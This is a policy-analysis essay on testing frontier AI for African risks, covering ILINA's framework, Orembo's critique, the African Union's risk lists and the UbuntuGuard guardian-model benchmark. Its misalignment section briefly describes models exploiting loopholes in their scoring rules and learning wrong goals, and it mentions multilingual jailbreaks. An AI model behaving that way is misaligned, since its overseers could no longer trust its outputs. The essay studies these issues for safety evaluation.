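Frontier models are already on their way into these settings. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. A failure there could be as ordinary as a mistranslation. In *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, Pollard (2026) reports the foundation's warning that a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's report that her water had broken as "thrown away water". An experienced midwife would probably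 catch the mistake, but many clinics are short of midwives.

Ireri and colleagues add that one infrastructure failure leads to others. A power cut, for instance, stops a clinic's refrigerators and internet connection, and then whatever depends on them. They cite a general review of cascading failures in cities, but no case in which an AI error set off such a cascade in Africa. Their figures show that African systems have little slack, but not how much harm a model would do there.

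Limited use of digital technology may also reduce exposure. A hospital with paper records gives a hacker little to attack, and people who are offline cannot take a chatbot's advice. Ireri and colleagues reply that AI can affect such people indirectly, through decisions that outsiders make about them or false stories that spread by radio and text message. That is plausible for incitement to violence, but less so for cyberattacks, because poor connectivity probably gives some protection.

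### What AI must add, and how fast

Two further conditions narrow the definition. The first, which Ireri and colleagues call amplification, is that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. For example, the case counts if a militia would have killed 500 people over several months anyway and AI-written incitement helps it kill 3,000, but not if it would have killed 3,000 regardless. They borrow the idea from the "but-for" test in law and argue that resources should go where removing the AI would make the difference. Anthropic's 2023 definition had a similar condition. California's is easier to meet, since a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

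The second condition is that the harm must be sudden, a break from what came before. Ireri and colleagues would class 1,000 deaths spread over a decade, for example, as a societal impact of AI and leave them to other methods. This condition excludes most slow and institutional harms, including many that other African critics care about most.

The framework may also exclude ILINA's own clinic example. Two extra deaths at each of 1,000 clinics within a few months would total 2,000, enough to meet the main threshold, but nobody at any one clinic would notice a break with the past. The but-for test would also be hard to apply, because some of those patients would have seen no clinician without the AI tool, and the tool might have saved others. The framework suits a massacre or a released pathogen much better than a bad AI medical assistant, although most of the evidence comes from the health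 system.

An evaluator using the framework starts with a past disaster, traces the steps that led to it, and asks where a frontier model could have made it much worse. If there is a plausible answer, the evaluator builds a threat model (a structured account of how the harm could occur) and designs a test around it. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on past events will miss new kinds of disaster.

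The ILINA Program proposes different techniques for building threat models depending on local conditions. Where AI expertise is scarce, outside specialists could estimate what a model can do while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would follow. For weak states, the program favours system-theoretic process analysis, an engineering method that examines how people and machines lose control of a process. An analyst might ask, for example, whether a human supervisor could still stop an AI agent if the internet connection dropped. If not, the system should fail safely without the supervisor. In conflict zones, evaluators could test whether a model will write incitement tailored to local ethnic divisions or supply information for choosing targets. These conflict-zone tests are the most concrete in the paper, and developers seem most likely to adopt them.

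### Misalignment

Ireri and colleagues limited their case in one respect. They concluded that there is no distinctly African way for a model to become misaligned, in the sense of failing to follow human intent.

Training adjusts a model so that it scores better on some measure. The mathematics is the same everywhere, so a model that exploits loopholes in its scoring rule will do so in both Lagos and London. Developers everywhere also use the same basic neural network designs, which can learn the wrong goal if that goal coincided with the right one during training. African data differs from other data, but Ireri and colleagues regard it as one part of the range of human behaviour. When a model trained mostly on other data fails in Africa, they see the failure as exposing a weakness the model already had to distributional shift, the general problem of using a model in conditions that differ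 from those of its training.

The points about mathematics and design are convincing. The point about data is true almost by definition, since by the same reasoning no human community could have its own threat model, however unusual its circumstances. It also doesn't address how often the failures occur, which a developer or a health ministry would want to know. A universal mechanism can still cause failures mainly in places that the training data barely covers, as the lower refusal rates in African languages illustrate.

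Their example is also doubtful because it is largely a case of misuse. They imagine a biology model whose safety rules do not hold in every language, so that someone can use it to design a toxic agent in a country with weak oversight. The conclusion still helps ILINA in one respect, because if African conditions reveal flaws that exist everywhere, even developers who care only about their customers at home have a reason to test there.

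### The cost of finding out

Ireri and colleagues report no test results. Nobody yet knows whether tests built on their framework would find severe risks that the standard ones miss.

They blame cost in part, but one of their figures looks wrong. They estimate $6,000 a month for a project that needs 50 million output tokens at $10 per million. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500, and $6,000 would pay for a year at 50 million tokens a month. Extra models, input text and failed runs would add to the bill. Running open models on one's own hardware costs more at the outset. A machine that can handle a mid-sized model costs $4,500 to $9,000, and a refurbished cluster that can run the largest costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more.

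Evaluators can save money by using small models for routine work and expensive ones only for difficult cases, or by running compressed models on cheaper machines. The UK AI Security Institute offers its testing software, Inspect, for free. Ireri and colleagues also suggest applying to OpenAI and Google DeepMind for research grants, but this would make evaluators dependent on companies whose models they may be testing. Model access may cost less than Ireri and colleagues calculate, so local data and expert time could well be the larger obstacles. In fields such as public health, the data may not exist, and collecting it can take so long that the results arrive after the system is already in use.

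### The developers' response

Developers have conceded part of the argument. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum said that local conditions can make an answer more dangerous, which is close to what Ireri and colleagues mean by vulnerability. The brief does not discuss damage thresholds.

Since nobody can test thousands of languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers. Evaluators would test capabilities fully in a few priority languages and run more basic tests in others. Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety standard and some research funding. Criteria for the top tier include the number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups and the availability of data. The data criterion would probably put most African languages in the bottom tier, though Swahili might rank higher. The Forum wants wider coverage for jailbreaks, because an attacker can pick any language,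 however few people speak it.

African evaluators might struggle to take part. The Forum wants people who combine native fluency with expertise in weapons or cybersecurity, and it expects the most sensitive tests to stay private. Export controls may also restrict who can see them. The Forum names national AI safety institutes as natural partners, which would favour countries that have one.

The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 are broader and vaguer. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms among the signatories, but no African company. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes two pledges, the first to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs and productivity and the second to strengthen evaluation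 across languages, cultures and real-world uses. Commentators in Tech Policy Press worry that the second could become a box-checking exercise, and want independent evaluators and regular publication of results.

There is no public sign that the brief or the commitments have led to a test in Africa. Kenya's work on the joint Swahili test came earlier and dealt with ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks. It did not simulate a power cut or a clinic with no doctor.

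The closest thing since then is a coalition announced by the Gates Foundation in September 2026. Its 60 partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, and it hopes to reach more than 3 billion people within five years. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the partners call for benchmarks in low-resource languages and for model-makers to use them. A secretariat will track each partner's promises, but Pollard reports that the coalition was still working out its governance at the launch. Its main aim is to make AI useful in more languages, and better language data would not show whether a model could cost Kenya 5% of its GDP.

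## The argument that standard harm lists leave out African priorities

The ILINA Program's definition of severe risk covers only sudden harm, so it would leave out a credit-scoring system that turned away market traders year after year. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) argues that AI safety should cover gradual harms like this one. She works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

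### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo was responding to the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Spiniello, 2026, *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued there that if countries align how they test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety will travel with the technology. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

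Model risk, in her terms, comes from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how institutions use a system and whom it affects. She accepts that model risks deserve serious attention. But a model can pass every test for them and still cause harm in another country, because the institutions and people around it are different even though the model is the same. She gives four examples:

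- A credit-scoring system quietly excludes informal workers.
- Citizens cannot meaningfully refuse a digital identity programme.
- An automated welfare system offers no way to appeal.
- A medical translation model fails in a language that nobody tested.

Orembo calls these harms existential because of their "slow violence", although they may look like ordinary administrative failures. A trader who can't borrow may lose her livelihood without any single event that would appear in an incident report.

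Orembo also thinks that the usual safety measures assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press able to expose failures. A company that discloses a flaw in a transparency report may face a regulator or a lawsuit in a country with all of these, but the report may change nothing where they are missing.

Few countries in the global South belong to the network of AI safety institutes, and the institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with developers for access to models. Countries outside the network have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. At the Geneva meeting, Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about its risks.

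Orembo documents a real case involving translation, but none involving credit, identity or welfare. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report in Geneva, found that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". But translation is the example that fits her distinction least well, because a model that confuses a medicine with a poison has failed at its task, and testers could discover this before anyone used it in a clinic.

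### The African Union's two lists

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) names ten main risks. The table lists them alongside AILuminate's categories and the dangers on the companies' lists.

| Risk in the African Union's strategy | Nearest standard category |
|---|---|
| Carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste | None |
| Bias and discrimination | Hate, in part |
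| Privacy and personal data | Privacy |
| Wider gaps between women and men | None |
| Job losses | None |
| Unequal access to AI | None |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Misinformation and hate speech that divide societies | Hate; harmful manipulation |
| Election manipulation, foreign influence and unlawful surveillance | Election advice and harmful manipulation, but nothing on surveillance |
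| Loss or misuse of indigenous knowledge and heritage | None |

Five of the ten have no counterpart in the standard lists. Four of these (job losses, unequal access, gender gaps and environmental damage) are effects on whole societies, which no set of prompts could reveal. The fifth, indigenous knowledge, could be tested by asking a model about a healing practice or a customary rule and having people from the community mark the answer.

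The African Union's separate section on safety and security looks much more like the standard harm lists. It covers cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and AI inside critical infrastructure and weapons. The Union took its three groups of threats from a British government paper, as it acknowledges in a footnote. It also worries that a system could wrongly predict a conflict and set off an arms race, and it wants a voice in debates about existential risk. African governments have therefore officially recognized AI risks to jobs, culture and the environment, but they haven't insisted on classing them as safety risks.

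The African Union's recommendations on testing mostly concern systems in use rather than models. It suggests incentives for citizens who find flaws through red-teaming. It also recommends impact assessments before and after a system is introduced, with affected communities taking part, and independent bodies that can offer redress. Each state would keep a public register of the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. This would partly solve the problem in Orembo's welfare example without requiring a benchmark.

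### What has happened since 2024

The Union planned to spend 2025 and 2026 on governance frameworks, national strategies, an advisory board and centres of excellence, including one for AI safety and security. A review would follow in 2027, and the main projects would start in 2028.

Governments have mostly produced more strategies. iAfrica reports that Ghana and Zimbabwe launched theirs in 2026, though none of the bodies Zimbabwe proposed was operating yet. Gabon was still finalising its strategy at the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

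The best comparative evidence comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition covers 39 African countries. African countries scored 22 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 worldwide. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that only 21% of the 170 African policy measures in the index are legally enforceable. Only 18% of countries worldwide require governments to disclose their own AI systems, so the register that the African Union wants would be unusual anywhere. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports new AI safety measures in Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. The index's data end in September 2025, which is too early to judge the whole first phase.

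### A risk profile and a plan

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest African account of AI risk. It isn't independent of the other work, since co-author Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, also contributed to the African Union's strategy, and another co-author, Cecil Abungu, is from ILINA.

Segun and colleagues organise African risks under the three headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio:

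- **Malicious use** includes surveillance, election interference, terrorist propaganda, and scams in which Ghanaian fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and obtain mobile money.
- **Malfunction** includes bias and unreliable answers, along with diagnostic tools that stop during a power cut.
- **Systemic risk** includes job losses, carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste.

African concerns fit easily under these headings, which weakens any simple contrast between Western and African ideas of safety. The international report already includes labour and the environment, but the narrower lists that developers use to test models leave them out.

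Some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusions. Segun and colleagues blame deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech for worsening ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war, but one of the articles they cite is about how Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts more widely. Their example of a lending system that rejected Black South African women is anecdotal, as they acknowledge. Their better-supported cases often involve facial recognition or content moderation, which a chatbot benchmark would not cover. This supports Orembo's claim that model tests miss much of the harm, but it also raises the question of whether such tests could ever catch it.

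Segun and colleagues also report that only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index's first edition (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability between November 2021 and November 2023. A single government policy, government action or project by a non-state group was enough to count, and only Kenya had all three. The figure predates the African Union's strategy, and the index's second edition changed its method, so comparing the two editions would not reliably show a trend.

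Their plan has five parts:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic harm.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI.
4. Build early warning systems for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

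Segun and colleagues propose an early warning system that would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time. They also warn that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition. A system that detects inflammatory messages in Oromo could also be used to detect dissent in that language.

The institute would test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Progress has been modest. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a multi-year grant that followed the paper and funds the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. The hub brings money and staff to the subject, but a university programme lacks the standing of a continental institute. In July 2026, Orembo was still calling for a regional institute under the African Union, arguing that most of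 Africa's 54 countries could not realistically build their own.

### What people outside the institutions say

Researchers and officials wrote all these lists, but activists have raised some of the same concerns from direct experience. In Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, digital rights activists fear that the authorities will use new facial recognition cameras for surveillance. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan activists object to similar cameras, which the police credited with helping to catch more than 836 suspects. Cameras that identify people accurately can be used in a crackdown as well as in a criminal investigation.

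There is less evidence about the wider public's views. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that in a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans, about two-thirds had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. Asking people to rank AI risks would therefore produce poor answers. Evaluators would probably learn more by asking about loans, clinics or police cameras, then working out for themselves where AI is involved.

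Google tried something similar in its Amplify Initiative, asking African professionals to write difficult questions from their own fields. The 155 participants came from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda and included health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and human rights advocates. They wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages. One was whether Nigeria needs a campaign against young smokers' belief that their age protects them.

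### UbuntuGuard

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) turned some of the English questions into a benchmark for guardian models. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in the relevant country. Two other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into African languages, and the final test set has 2,307 items in ten of those languages. Guardian models have to judge whether each conversation follows the rules.

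Its score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the guardian flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 200 conversations break the rules, and a guardian flags 40, of which 30 are real violations. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 30% and its F1 is 43 out of 100. A guardian that flagged all 200 would have an F1 of 67, so when about half of conversations break the rules, a score near or below 67 is poor.

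Some of the guardians use a fixed list of harms, while others use rules the user supplies. The table also includes DeepSeek 3.1, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Source of its rules | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed list | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| PolyGuard | Fixed list | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard | Fixed list | 87 | 70 | 67 |
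| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Supplied | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Supplied | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Supplied | 98 | 83 | 81 |

The 47-point gap between Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B is in English, so language can't explain it. The fixed list is a likely cause, since Llama Guard 3 can't detect violations of rules outside its list. But the two models also differ in size and training, and CultureGuard, which also uses a fixed list, scored 87 in English. A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same conversations with and without the written rules.

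The drop from the English column to the last column is a better measure of the effect of language. The drop is 13 points for Llama Guard 3 and 19 for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, so supplying the rules did not shrink it. gpt-oss-safeguard 20B lost about 12 of the 19 points when the conversation changed language and the other seven when the rules did too. Eight of the ten models that could use supplied rules did better when those rules stayed in English, so keeping them in English is an easy precaution for anyone deploying such a model.

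Bad translation may explain part of the loss. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to discard poor translations, and only 98 of 388 Igbo test items remained. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, set the cut-off score for every language by checking 20 items each.

A more basic problem is that GPT-5 decided what a good answer must contain, although African experts chose the questions. The four native speakers judged whether the translations kept their meaning and suited the culture, not whether a Ghanaian doctor or a Kenyan imam would endorse the rules. UbuntuGuard therefore does not establish what rules Africans would want, though it does show that guardians with fixed lists can miss violations of other rules and that most guardians do worse in African languages.

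### The GSMA-backed benchmark

The most common categories in the African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark are mostly standard ones. The eight largest make up 73% of its items, and the largest, harmful instructions, makes up 14.5%. This could be read as evidence that African participants share the standard priorities.

But GSMA does not say who chose the categories. The language models that graded the entries awarded points for "classification accuracy", so participants may have had to fit their attacks to a list from the organisers. If so, the percentages reflect that list as well as the participants' concerns. Each attack also had to make a model produce something harmful, so a participant who cared most about losing a call-centre job or being unable to challenge a welfare decision could not submit that concern.

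### Whether these harms belong in a model test

Developers' best defence rests on the same limit. Whether a claimant can appeal against a welfare decision depends on the agency and the courts, and the same software could be used in a country where appeals work. A surveillance test might even favour the more harmful system, because a more accurate camera system is more useful for tracking protesters. On this view, exclusion and surveillance are matters for law and audits, and adding them to a benchmark would only let a ministry claim that its system had passed.

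The critics' own proposals support much of this. The African Union relies heavily on data protection, consumer and competition law, procurement standards and labour protections. Segun and colleagues doubt that AI can handle the social predictions involved in predictive policing and credit scoring, so they advise against both uses even with relevant local training data. If they are right, a good test score would not justify using AI for either purpose.

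Orembo's four examples need different remedies. Testers can check medical translation directly. An auditor could check credit scoring by comparing how a system treats traders and salaried workers with similar repayment histories, if someone had collected those histories. Compulsory digital identity and welfare decisions that cannot be appealed are mainly legal problems. Kenya's Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial for new AI applications, which could expose problems that appear only when real institutions use a system.

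Orembo replies that safety claims affect deployment whether or not testers intend them to. A country that can't evaluate an imported system must depend on foreign evidence, and may take "safe" to cover more than the tests did. The law she would otherwise rely on is often weak. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of 135 countries, and thinks governments treat AI safety too much as a technical problem.

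Orembo does not identify an African government that bought a harmful system because the system had passed a safety test. Without such a case, her argument is a good reason for evaluators to state which languages, uses and local conditions their results cover, but a weaker reason to require one test to cover every harm on the African Union's list.
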